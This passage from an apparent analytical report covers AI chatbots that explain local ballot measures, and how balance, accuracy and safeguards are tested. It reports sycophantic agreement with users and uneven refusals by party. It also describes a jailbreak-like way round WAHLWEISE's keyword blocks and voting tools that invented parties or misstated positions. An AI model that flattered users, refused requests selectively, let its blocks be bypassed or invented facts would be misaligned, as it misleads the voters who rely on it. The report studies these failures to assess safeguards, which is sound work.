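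Each point could be worth more votes on a library levy than in a presidential race, because more voters are probably near the middle on the levy. But those voters can just as easily change their minds again when a neighbour mentions the library's reserve.

### Could an explainer change the result of the levy vote?

The effect on the margin depends on three quantities:

change in margin = 2 × votes cast × share of voters who read the explainer × net switching

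Net switching is the share of readers who switch to Yes minus the share who switch to No. Each switched vote changes the margin by two votes.

Suppose 10% of the invented county's 8,000 voters read an explainer that leans against the levy, and a net 5% of those readers switch from Yes to No. Those 40 switched votes would cut the levy's lead by 80 votes, or one percentage point. The levy was ahead by 160 votes, so it would still pass by 80.

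| Case | Readers | Net switching | Change in margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 800 | 5% to No | 80 | Passes by 80 |
| Twice as many readers | 1,600 | 5% to No | 160 | Tie |
| Twice as much switching | 800 | 10% to No | 160 | Tie |
| No net switching | 800 | 0% | 0 | Passes by 160 |
| Two products, opposite leans | 480 and 320 | 5% to No and 5% to Yes | 16 | Passes by 144 |

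The assumption of 10% readership is generous if only chatbots count, because 8% of adults used one for any kind of election information in 2026. If search summaries also count, it could be too low. The 5% figure is close to what the history summaries would imply for an evenly divided electorate, but it is a guess. If the explainer were as persuasive as the open conversation about basic income, the margin would move by 336 votes and the levy would fail, compared with a shift of 16 votes if it had the effect of the hidden persuasion.

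Explainers can influence voters even when net switching is zero. If 8% of 800 readers moved to Yes and another 8% to No, 128 people would have changed their votes, but the margin would be the same. Some of them might have been misled. Offsetting switches are most likely when a chatbot agrees with whatever each resident already seems to think, or when its errors are random.

When two products lean in opposite directions, most of the effect cancels out. In the table, 480 residents use one that leans towards No and 320 use one that leans towards Yes, which leaves a difference of eight switched votes. If residents were evenly split between the products, there would be no difference. But competition between AI companies guarantees this cancellation only if the leans come from the models themselves. If both products rely on the same three web pages, they may well lean the same way, and the effect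 would return to the full 80 votes.

The original margin matters more than any of this. If the levy had passed 55% to 45%, half of the 800 readers would have had to switch their votes to produce a tie. No experiment on an ordinary explainer suggests an effect nearly that large.

### If the levy needs 60%

Under a supermajority rule, an explainer can decide a vote that doesn't look close. Suppose a levy needs 60% to pass, which is 4,800 of 8,000 votes. Without the explainer, it would get 4,832 votes, 1,664 more than the No side. If the explainer leads 40 of those Yes voters to switch to No, the levy gets 4,792 votes and fails.

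The same rule can make an explainer irrelevant to the result. The levy that got 51% had 4,080 Yes votes and needed 720 more to reach 60%. Nine in ten of the explainer's 800 readers would have had to switch from No to Yes. A one-point shift in the margin (half a point in the Yes share) can be decisive at 60.2% but not at 51%, because its effect depends on how far the vote is from the required share.

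A 60% rule also changes the effect of votes from people who would otherwise have left the question blank. With a simple majority, a new Yes and a new No cancel out. With a 60% rule, it takes three new Yes votes to offset two new No votes, so an explainer that persuaded equal numbers of these people to vote each way would hurt the levy.

### When many residents read the same explanation

The formula gives the average effect of an explainer, but an error that everyone reads also makes results less predictable. Suppose each of the 800 readers has a 10% chance of getting an inflated cost for the levy, and one in five people who get that figure changes their vote from Yes to No. If everyone gets a separate explanation with independent errors, about 80 people see the wrong cost and about 16 of them switch. The margin falls by about 32 votes, and the levy passes.

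Now suppose they all read the same text, which also has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is right, nobody is misled. If it is wrong, all 800 are misled, 160 of them switch, and the levy loses by 160 votes. An average of 80 people are misled in both cases, but only the shared text puts the result at risk.

Errors are also easier to discover when people make them independently. If one resident thinks the levy costs $75 and her neighbour thinks it costs $750, they have a reason to look at the county's notice. If both read $750, their agreement makes the figure seem more reliable. Residents might then repeat the figure at a public hearing or in an online group, where it could become a source for the next explainer.

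Chatbot advice can also lead voters to act together without knowing it. Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter who consulted Claude about her ballot, wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Claude advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over council member Nithya Raman. Both women advanced and Pratt did not. There is no sign that chatbots decided that race. But other voters with the same aim could easily have received the same advice, and if that advice had relied on a bad poll, they would all have made the same mistake.

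Shared explanations predate AI. When a town had one weekly newspaper, most residents who read about a levy read the same article, so its mistakes reached all of them. But people could also argue about the same set of facts, and one correction could reach most of them. A published AI voter guide could work the same way. Private chatbot answers can spread an error just as widely, but the error is much harder to correct.

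The best argument for explainers is that they could bring more people into the debate. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* points out that language models can adjust answers to a person's expertise, respond to follow-up questions and work in dozens of languages. With a decent explainer, a resident who can't follow a legal notice in English might be able to ask the county board a sensible question about the library's reserve.

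The BallotBot results give this idea some support. Its users spent 80% more time looking into a question they had chosen themselves, though they were no more likely to find the answer. Ash and colleagues also asked people how much money they would want for answering another quiz question, to gauge how much effort this seemed to take. Among people who knew little about their ballot measure beforehand, BallotBot users asked for about 6 cents less than guide users, who wanted 47 cents. The gap appeared only among people who had seen their score on the first quiz, perhaps because those who hadn't seen it didn't realise how much the chatbot was helping.

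The official guide may be better than BallotBot at helping voters give reasons for their views, which they need in a debate. Some participants reopened their guide or chatbot during the week between the two surveys. Those who reopened BallotBot later got more quiz questions right than other BallotBot users, but their explanations of how they planned to vote were not clearly better. Those who reopened the guide gave better explanations than other guide users, but got no more questions right. This is weak evidence because participants chose whether to go back. The difference may be because the guide prints the arguments for and against each measure in full, while BallotBot users saw them only if they asked.

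## What a balanced explanation of a local question is

An AI explainer usually covers a ballot question in a paragraph or two, so someone has to decide what makes such a short account fair. There are at least five rival standards, and each gives a poor result on some ordinary local question. AI companies mostly test whether their models treat the political left and right alike, and those tests may reveal little about how the models explain a library levy.

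### Equal space and equal quality

The simplest standard is equal space, where each side gets the same number of words or arguments. Anyone can check this without knowing about libraries. But if nobody has organised against the levy, an explainer can only fill the No half with arguments that no one in the county has made.

Equal space also gives a false claim as much room as a true one. Suppose an opponent claims in a leaflet that all the levy money will go on salaries, and the library's budget shows that only half will. One sentence for each would leave the reader to guess which is right. Counting words also doesn't show whether a writer chose "$1.75 a month" or "$450 over six years", since both are about the same length.

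A second standard is equal quality of argument, which means giving both cases the same depth, care and evidence. This standard fails when one side has a worse argument. Suppose the taxpayers' group says that the library could run on its $300,000 reserve for all six years. The old levy would have brought in $2.16 million over that time, so an explainer could make this argument look strong only by leaving out the arithmetic.

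Asking for equal effort is more sensible. The AI should look for each side's best argument, even if one turns out to be weaker. The taxpayers' group's best argument is probably that the library should spend some of its reserve first and ask for a smaller levy.

### Weight in proportion to evidence

A third standard is to give each claim as much weight as the evidence supports. This works well for the leaflet, because the explainer can report its claim and add that the budget contradicts it.

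Evidence can't settle whether longer opening hours are worth $75 a year, and many votes on a levy depend on that question. An explainer can only give the cost and the hours and leave the judgement to the voter.

The other problem is that one side may have supplied most of the evidence, as the committee of library supporters did with its two web pages. Treating those pages as one source would keep the committee's predictions from being counted twice, but the explanation would still lack facts that nobody has published.

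### Acceptance by both sides

A fourth standard is that both sides accept the explanation. The strict form requires them to accept the whole text, which gives each side a veto over inconvenient facts. The committee might reject any version that mentions the reserve. Both sides might also accept a text that leaves something out. If homeowners run both groups, neither may think to mention tenants, whose landlords could pass the tax on to them.

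In the milder form, each side only has to accept the description of its own view. This is known as the Ideological Turing Test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. The taxpayers' group would probably fail an explainer that said only that "opponents worry about higher taxes". The test can't be run where there are no organised opponents to judge the description.

This short explanation of the levy does fairly well on all four standards:

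> The levy would cost the owner of a $300,000 home $75 a year for six years. It would replace a levy that costs the same owner $54 a year and expires this year whatever voters decide. The old levy provides 60% of the library's budget. Supporters say the library would close on evenings and weekends without the new one. A taxpayers' group says the library should first spend its $300,000 reserve, which would cover the loss of the old levy for ten months.

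The explanation still opens with the cost and ends with the opponents' arguments, and another writer might reverse both choices. But a reader can work out how much her tax bill would change, and she knows who made each argument.

### How AI companies test for balance

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that mostly applies the equal-quality standard. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair covers the same subject from opposing political positions, such as the Democratic and Republican approaches to healthcare. The tasks include persuasive essays, analysis and funny stories. A language model grades whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

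Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% and 96% for the company's models in April, and newer models have scored higher.

| Reported | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
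| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 (no system prompt) | 98.3% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (no system prompt) | 94.9% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

The September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The 99% figure comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on an automated website that attributes the figure to an Anthropic post. In the site's own test of 36 pairs, two AI judges rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That result is consistent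 with 99%, but also with a score in the eighties.

The scores in the table aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic updates the test from time to time and only some models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed. The September improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 came from fairer responses when users asked for humorous stories with a political point or asked to be talked into a position, neither of which a resident wants when asking what the library levy would do.

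In the 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the grader and one of the models being tested. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs that both graded, which is somewhat reassuring. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. If people disagree that often about what is even-handed, the difference between 96% and 99% can't mean very much.

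OpenAI's approach is broader. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from an angry liberal version through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. A model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
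- refusing to answer without a good reason

The fourth fault, which OpenAI calls asymmetric coverage, closely resembles latent slant. It was one of the three most common faults when bias appeared. OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and did worse on emotionally charged ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations with Claude are about elections or voting. If ChatGPT's share is similar, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean bias in as many as one in 50 election answers.

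OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeats the company's principle that ChatGPT should be "objective by default" and shouldn't hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users. The post mentions the 2025 evaluation but gives no new scores.

### Would these tests notice a slant about a sewer?

A paired test, which compares a chatbot's essays for and against a proposal, probably can't reliably detect slant in its neutral explanations. Suppose a town votes on a sewer bond that would stop septic tanks from leaking into a lake. People near the lake would gain most, and everyone on the system would pay. When asked to explain the bond, a chatbot might always open with the clean lake and leave the monthly charge to the last sentence. It might still write equally good essays for and against the bond and get full marks on the paired test. The test would miss the slant in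 the neutral explanation because there is no opposing version to compare it with.

OpenAI's test includes neutral questions, but its topics come from national party platforms and cultural disputes. It also excludes answers that depend on web search, so it can't detect a slant that comes from the town's own web page.

Zoning is harder still, because a proposal for new apartments can divide both parties, with owners on one side and renters on the other. A grader checking for liberal or conservative bias might miss that an answer described the whole question from the homeowner's point of view. This kind of grading suits school bonds better, since arguments about taxes and public spending partly follow party lines. But Barmettler's study of Swiss referendums found that a model's general political leaning is a poor guide to how it treats a specific proposal.

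Anthropic acknowledges that its test mainly covers current US national politics, that it examines one answer at a time, and that there is no agreed definition of political bias. So a score of 99% is good evidence that Claude will help a Democrat and a Republican equally well with a speech, but weak evidence that its explanation of the library levy will be balanced.

A local version wouldn't be hard to build. Researchers could take 50 real measures, leave web search on, and ask each chatbot a neutral question and one from each side. People who had read the local documents could then grade the answers. The graders would need to agree on which facts were important, which is the same problem on a smaller scale.

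### Influence that resembles deliberation

The fifth standard judges an explainer by whether it changes people's opinions in roughly the way that informed discussion would. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests this using deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them carefully checked briefing material. The participants then discuss the material in small groups and question experts who disagree, before the organisers survey them again.

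The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 people and assigned each one a topic and one of six chatbots. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, while a control group chatted with it about travel. Nobody told the chatbots to persuade. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the conversations with the change in the original poll.

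The two tended to move in the same direction. The pattern was statistically significant for the proposals about national politics (p = 0.02) and AI chatbots (p = 0.01), but there was no sign of it among the people who talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects.

However, the chatbots didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The average gap between them narrowed by 0.31 points in the original polls but was essentially unchanged after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with users more than a neighbour with opposing views would, though they didn't test this.

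The researchers conclude that the models' influence is broadly desirable, which seems a little generous. A correlation across 65 proposals could hold even if chatbots moved people the wrong way on a number of them, and a voter deciding on a levy cares only about that levy. Chatbots and deliberative polls could also agree because they share a bias. Experts choose a poll's briefing material, as the researchers acknowledge, and a chatbot may have learned from similar expert writing.

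They also acknowledge that if a chatbot gave people better information than the poll did, their opinions might move the other way, and the test would count that against the chatbot.

The larger obstacle to using the test locally is that it requires a deliberative poll on the same question, and no one is going to hold one on a $75 library levy. More than half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, and the rest were about national issues such as taxes and climate policy.

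### A panel of voters as the author

Writing an explanation takes fewer people than running a deliberative poll. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen voters, chosen to resemble the state's electorate, spend several days studying one statewide measure and questioning both campaigns and independent experts. Then they write a page of key findings and arguments for and against, which goes into the official voter guide.

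*Designing a personal voting guide* (2025) treats Oregon's experience as proof that such a panel can be trusted to study a measure for voters who don't have time to. In an online experiment on one 2010 measure, reading the panel's statement changed what Oregon voters knew and how they intended to vote. The change in voting intentions doesn't by itself show that the statement was balanced. But there is more reason to trust that change than one produced by most explainers, because the panellists had no stake in the campaign and had heard both sides at length.

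A panel would also handle a levy that nobody has organised against well. Its members could ask the library's director how much money is in reserve, as a reporter would.

The drawback is the cost. Paying 24 people $150 a day for four days comes to $14,400, before staff and rooms. That is about 3% of what the levy would raise in a year, and few counties would spend that much. *Designing a personal voting guide* therefore proposes an online process that would produce similar findings and arguments without convening a panel. Users could adapt the guide to their political values, the sources they trust and how much detail they want. This would make it more useful to each voter but harder to call balanced. A resident who trusts only the Friends of the Library might never see the taxpayers' case.

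### Starting from the legal text

Ballotpedia avoids many of these arguments by limiting the purpose of its summaries. According to Ballotpedia's *Our methodology on original summaries of ballot measures*, staff base their summaries of statewide measures on the full legal text and may read the ballot title, official analyses and campaign statements only for context. They also write their own titles, partly to avoid bias in the official ones. Each article opens with one or two sentences on what a Yes vote would do and one or two on what a No vote would do.

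A major advantage of this rule is that anyone can check the result. If a summary of the levy gives the wrong rate, readers can find the error by comparing it with the resolution. The rule also excludes the committee's prediction about evening closures, since a prediction isn't part of the law.

But it also excludes the reserve. The legal text of a tax normally gives the rate, the dates and the purpose, but little about what would happen if voters rejected it. It may not mention the expiring levy. A voter who read only the legal effect of a No vote might think nothing would change, even though the library would lose 60% of its income.

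The rule is also looser for local measures, where Ballotpedia uses a combination of the ballot wording and the full text, depending on its resources. This is understandable given how many local measures there are, but the county lawyers' wording can carry over into the explanation when nobody else is checking it. A good explainer could start from the legal text and then add the budget, clearly separating what the law would do from what people expect to happen.

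### Data centres on the ballot

An explainer's balance is tested hardest when its maker has something to gain from the question. AI companies need data centres, and in November 2026 many communities voted on whether to allow them. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

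Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that the main concerns were electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also emphasises pollution and the years of campaigning by Black environmental organisers before the votes.

All five standards have problems here. Equal space is easy enough to provide, since both sides have plenty to say. Weighing the evidence is harder, because a data centre's effect on household bills may depend on a contract between the developer and the power company that the public may not be able to read. The two sides are unlikely to accept the same account of that effect. The legal text of a zoning referendum would probably not mention electricity bills, though they were among voters' main worries. On deliberation, Hewitt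 and colleagues are especially concerned about cases where a chatbot's influence differs from a poll's in a way that benefits the chatbot's maker.

Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) tracks bans, limits on power use, zoning referendums, agreements with developers and advisory questions. A Yes vote can mean either restricting data centres or allowing them, so the site sorts every measure by its effect. A chatbot that confused the two meanings would lead voters to mark the wrong box, even if it presented the arguments fairly.

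There seems to be no published study of how chatbots explained these measures, and the results can't substitute for one. Any lean towards the industry was clearly too weak to save it, but a shift of a point or two could easily go unnoticed in defeats this widespread. These measures were also unusual for local questions because many voters had probably heard about the project near them and formed an opinion before they asked a chatbot anything, which isn't true of most library levies.

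The variation in wording would let such a study distinguish a bias towards Yes from a bias towards the industry. If a chatbot favoured Yes on everything, perhaps because it makes any proposal sound clear and reasonable, its explanations would lean against data centres where Yes means a ban and towards them where Yes means approval. If it favoured the industry, its explanations would lean towards No on the bans and Yes on the approvals. Researchers could still put the 41 questions to current chatbots and see which pattern appears, as long as they kept the election results out of the chatbots' search results.

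OpenAI bans political advertising on ChatGPT and the use of its products for mass campaign messages about ballot measures. Neither rule covers ChatGPT's own answer to a resident who asks about a nearby data centre.

### Should an explainer recommend a vote?

Refusing to recommend a vote looks like the safest way to stay neutral. In 2024, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked directly. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) found that the models tested usually gave a recommendation when pressed, so companies seem to discourage recommendations more than they prevent them.

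Atkinson and Saproza tested how good such advice is. They took 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election and gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's views on taxes, immigration and climate change, along with how much each issue mattered to that person. Gemini then had to name the party that person should have voted for. To judge its choice, they scored how well each party matched the voter:

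match = −(sum over the three issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. If a voter is two points from a party on taxes (importance 5), three points away on immigration (importance 2) and in full agreement on climate, the match is −(10 + 6 + 0) = −16, where zero is a perfect match.

Gemini's results are the best argument against refusing to name a party. Its choice matched voters better than their actual vote did in just over half of cases and worse in just over 12%. Most of the rest had already voted for the party it named. The improvement was 43% larger among people with the least interest in politics than among those with the most, and 32% larger among the least educated than the most educated.

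But the test makes the advice look better than it is, because it counts only the three issues Gemini was given. Real voters also care about other policies, leaders and past performance, so almost any method based only on those three issues would beat their actual votes on this score.

Comparing Gemini with a simple formula is fairer, because both used the same information. The two agreed for just under 70% of voters. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% for the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5%. Atkinson and Saproza could suggest reasons but couldn't establish the cause. This is a good argument for chatbots refusing to give voting advice, because a chatbot could give millions of people advice with the same hidden bias, whereas anyone can inspect a formula and object to it.

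Few people ask Claude whom or what to vote for. Anthropic examined 250,000 conversations from one week and found that such requests made up about 0.01% of those in the US, which is 25 conversations at most. Far more people asked for information, such as where a candidate stands. Refusing to recommend a vote therefore removes little of an explainer's possible influence, because a chatbot can still describe the levy in a way that makes Yes look like the obvious choice.

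Refusals can also be uneven. In The Stochastic Parrot's small test, GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version of one email request seven times out of ten and the Democratic version once. Refusing to discuss a measure at all is worse than refusing to recommend a vote, since a resident with no newspaper may have no other way to learn about it.

A reasonable middle course for a chatbot discussing a ballot measure is to base its advice on what the voter says she wants. A resident might say that she rarely uses the library but would pay up to $30 more a year to keep it open in the evenings. The chatbot could reply that the levy would raise her bill by $21 compared with this year, that supporters expect evening closures without it, and that a Yes vote therefore fits what she has said if she believes the supporters. She can check each step and reject any she disagrees with. If she hasn't stated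 a preference, the chatbot has no good basis for recommending a vote and should only explain the levy.

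## Safeguards for explainers on contested local questions

AI companies prepared for the 2026 midterms mainly by improving their answers about how to vote. A resident who asks ChatGPT when her mail ballot is due can now get information that a specialist nonprofit maintains. If she asks whether her library needs a proposed levy, ChatGPT still relies on whatever it finds online.

An explainer can fail her in four ways, which need different safeguards:

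| Failure | Possible safeguards | Evidence that they work |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong or outdated fact | Official data, web search, vetted sources | Good for voting procedure, some for statewide measures |
| Latent slant | Training for even-handedness, asking from both sides | Mostly from tests on national politics |
| Facts from one side only | Documents from both sides, naming who made each claim | Very little |
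| A mistake that nobody corrects | A dated public text with a log of changes | Apparently none for AI explainers |

### What AI companies did for the midterms

By 20 October 2026, two weeks before the election, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with state and local officials. ChatGPT uses the data to answer questions about registration, deadlines, polling places and other requirements, and adds links to official sources. This should help with two weaknesses the audits found, outdated deadlines and answers that never mentioned the state's election website. OpenAI's announcement gives no accuracy figures from before and after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

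Democracy Works' data covers elections in jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people (Democracy Works, 2026), so it would include the invented county but not a town of 3,000 that votes on its own road tax. The data includes some ballot information, which might let ChatGPT tell a resident that the levy is on her ballot. But the examples in Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) are all practical, such as where to vote and what ID to bring.

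When someone asks Anthropic's Claude about registration, polling places, election dates or ballot information, a banner points them to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. The banner appears in addition to Claude's own answer, so a voter can still read a wrong deadline in the answer and never click through to TurboVote.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude searched the web when people asked about the midterms. It wrote more than 200 questions, each in three versions. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. Otherwise, they answered from training alone, which would be useless for a levy the county proposed after training ended. The topics Anthropic lists are candidates, voting procedures, polling, election dates and key races, so the test may not have included any ballot measures. It also measured only whether Claude searched, and a search can still return information about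 a neighboring county's library tax instead of the one the reader asked about.

Google announced in September that it was adding official data on polling places and deadlines to its AI search features and to Gemini. According to *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), some of this data also comes from Democracy Works. Three of the largest AI companies therefore depend partly on the same supplier. Sharing a supplier spreads good information widely, but a wrong deadline could reach users of all three.

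Other companies had done less by June, when Bernard (2026) compared their plans in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. Meta's election statement included nothing about safeguards for its chatbot. Microsoft didn't seem to have updated its plans from the previous election, and xAI had no clear election policy. Perplexity's 2024 election page was no longer active.

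OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages about ballot measures would stop the library supporters' committee from using ChatGPT to write thousands of personalised emails in favour of the levy. But OpenAI lets campaigns use ChatGPT for everyday writing and translation, so a volunteer could probably get help with a single web page. One page may be enough to shape a chatbot's answers when there is little else online about the subject.

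For questions about a measure's merits, the remaining safeguards are web search and the companies' general efforts to make their models even-handed. The Philadelphia Inquirer described advice that Claude gave a Los Angeles voter about the mayoral race, and none of the new voting information would have changed that advice.

The gap is understandable because no office can confirm that better opening hours are worth $75 a year in the way an election office can confirm a deadline. Companies also have a political reason for caution. Bernard points out that the right already accuses their models of bias against conservatives, and that any work on elections could attract more accusations.

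### How vetted sources work

One safeguard is to restrict an explainer to vetted sources, a fixed set of documents that people have checked. The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* describes an example, a chatbot for voters in Montgomery County, Maryland. The chatbot's builders collected pages from the state and county election boards, kept those relevant to the 2026 midterms and split them into passages of roughly 400 words.

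Software then converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the voter's question, and measures how similar the two lists are:

similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of the first list × length of the second)

A list's "length" is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If each list had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would both have length 5, so their similarity would be (12 + 12) ÷ 25, or 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) would score (12 − 12) ÷ 25, or zero. The software gives the seven highest-scoring passages to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which writes the answer from them.

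The software deletes any link that isn't on an approved list and refers a question to a person when the passages don't contain enough to answer it.

Limiting the software to an approved list of documents keeps out fake local newspapers, angry blog posts and pages about other towns with the same name. It also makes mistakes easier to trace, because there are only a few documents to check. But the software can still miss an important passage that doesn't resemble the question. If a resident asks what the library levy would do, the software may rank a table of reserves in the budget below seven passages that contain the word "levy". The answer would then leave out the reserve, even though the budget is on the approved list.

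The Montgomery County chatbot's builders treat partisan questions as out of scope and test its accuracy on voting procedure, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem. They planned a randomised trial for the November 2026 election to compare the chatbot with search and with a control group. The results should help show whether a chatbot improves people's knowledge of elections and trust in local officials, but not whether it can explain a contested tax.

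BallotBot is better evidence on that point, because its users made fewer mistakes on detailed questions than readers of the official voter guide. But its builders could take their text from that guide, whereas in a small county somebody would have to assemble the documents first.

Limiting an explainer to approved sources can protect residents from unreliable publishers, but it makes them more dependent on whoever chooses the sources. If the county clerk approves only the resolution, the legal notice and the library's own fact sheet, the explainer will present the county's case and include nothing from outside pages that contradict it. An open web search might at least have found the taxpayers' group.

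### Tools that got the parties' positions wrong

An AI tool that draws on reliable documents may still give unreliable answers. Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, two AI tools offered voters neutral information about the parties. Wahl.Chat used party manifestos and online sources, and WAHLWEISE used election programmes. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) tested both against Wahl-O-Mat, an official voting tool in which the parties themselves state whether they agree with, oppose or are neutral on a list of policies.

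In one test, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE each answered questions about five parties' positions on 38 policies, with every question worded two ways. Wahl.Chat's answer differed from the party's own in 25% of cases and gave the opposite position in 5.5%. WAHLWEISE's answer differed in 54%.

Those figures probably overstate the errors. A party may have given Wahl-O-Mat a position that isn't in its manifesto, in which case a well-designed tool should report that it can't determine the position. Dormuth and colleagues counted such answers from WAHLWEISE as neutral, and therefore as wrong whenever the party had taken a side.

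Some mistakes were real, though. WAHLWEISE missed the Social Democrats' support for military aid to Ukraine, although their programme explicitly mentioned it. Wahl.Chat concluded that the Free Democrats might oppose letting new heating systems run entirely on fossil fuels, because the party favoured climate-friendly technology, but the party had told Wahl-O-Mat that it supported allowing them. The chatbot had inferred a specific position from a general one, much as an explainer might assume that a library levy will pay for longer opening hours.

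The wording of the question also affected the answers, especially WAHLWEISE's. One version asked whether a party was neutral, in favour or opposed, and the other asked whether it agreed or not. For 99 of the 190 combinations of party and policy, WAHLWEISE answered "neutral" or "in favour" to the first version and "opposed" to the second. In 84 of these cases the first answer was "neutral", which the second version didn't offer. In the other 15, WAHLWEISE contradicted itself by answering "in favour" to one version and "opposed" to the other.

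Wahl.Chat was more consistent, but its answer to the same question sometimes changed from day to day. It first suggested that the Greens probably opposed lowering tariffs on Chinese electric cars. When asked again two days later, it said that its documents contained no clear position.

WAHLWEISE also blocked questions about sensitive terms such as the names of extremist groups, but the researchers could get around every block by asking a harmless question first. The tool then named the Free Democrats, a mainstream liberal party, as the closest match for a neo-Nazi group. A local campaigner could use a similar trick to produce an embarrassing answer and share it without the question.

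Similar problems appeared in the Netherlands a year later, although newer models are better at reading documents than the older ones both tools used. Before the municipal elections of March 2026, local media reported that AI voting tools were misleading voters in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen. Most of the reports concerned keus.nl, which used Claude. In written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)*, 2026), the interior minister agreed that such tools were giving advice based on errors and even on parties that didn't exist. According to a note to the minister (Ministerie van BZK, *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden*, 2026), the tools also mistakenly covered subjects that municipal councils don't decide.

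### VoteMate

VoteMate, an American nonprofit, comes closest to offering a national explainer for whole ballots. A voter enters her address and can then ask about the candidates and measures on her ballot. Stanford Impact Labs' *VoteMate* describes the service as free and available in all 50 states.

In May, VoteMate (2026) announced a partnership that gives it direct access to Ballotpedia's data, including data on ballot measures. It also uses ballot data from Democracy Works and information from Congress.gov. It planned a version that nonprofits and news organisations could put on their own websites. This version might suit a community radio station that can't afford a voter guide.

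VoteMate's answer about the library levy can't contain more than its sources do. For a local measure, they may contain little beyond the official wording, which would leave out the library's reserve. VoteMate could still give the correct tax rate and make clear that it has no other information, which would be better than guessing.

VoteMate may also go beyond explaining. According to MovingWorlds, its 2025 plans included scores for how well each option matched a voter's stated beliefs, which comes close to recommending a vote. Such a score would also be hard to calculate for the levy, since someone can love libraries and still think this library should spend its savings first. It is unclear whether the current version includes these scores.

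No published test of VoteMate's accuracy seems to exist yet. Stanford Impact Labs is funding an experiment on whether VoteMate helps voters make informed decisions. It is also funding an audit that will compare VoteMate's accuracy and neutrality with those of leading chatbots and record which election questions each will answer. VoteMate's chief executive and a Ballotpedia director are on the project team, so a test by outsiders would still be useful. The team's earlier experiment with Ballotpedia data had encouraging results but tested a different tool.

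### Which laws reach a chatbot's summary?

The European Union comes closest to having a rule that covers AI explainers. Its AI Act imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, including those built to influence how people vote in an election or referendum. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes local referendums. If a similar library vote took place in an EU town, the rule would cover a chatbot that the library's supporters built to win votes.

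The European Commission's test would probably not cover an ordinary explainer, because it considers what a system is intended to do, regardless of its actual effect. Latent slant is unintended, so a chatbot could sway many votes without meeting the test. The Commission also excludes a neutral chatbot that provides voting information for an election authority, and generally excludes news organisations unless they have ties to a campaign or offer voting advice.

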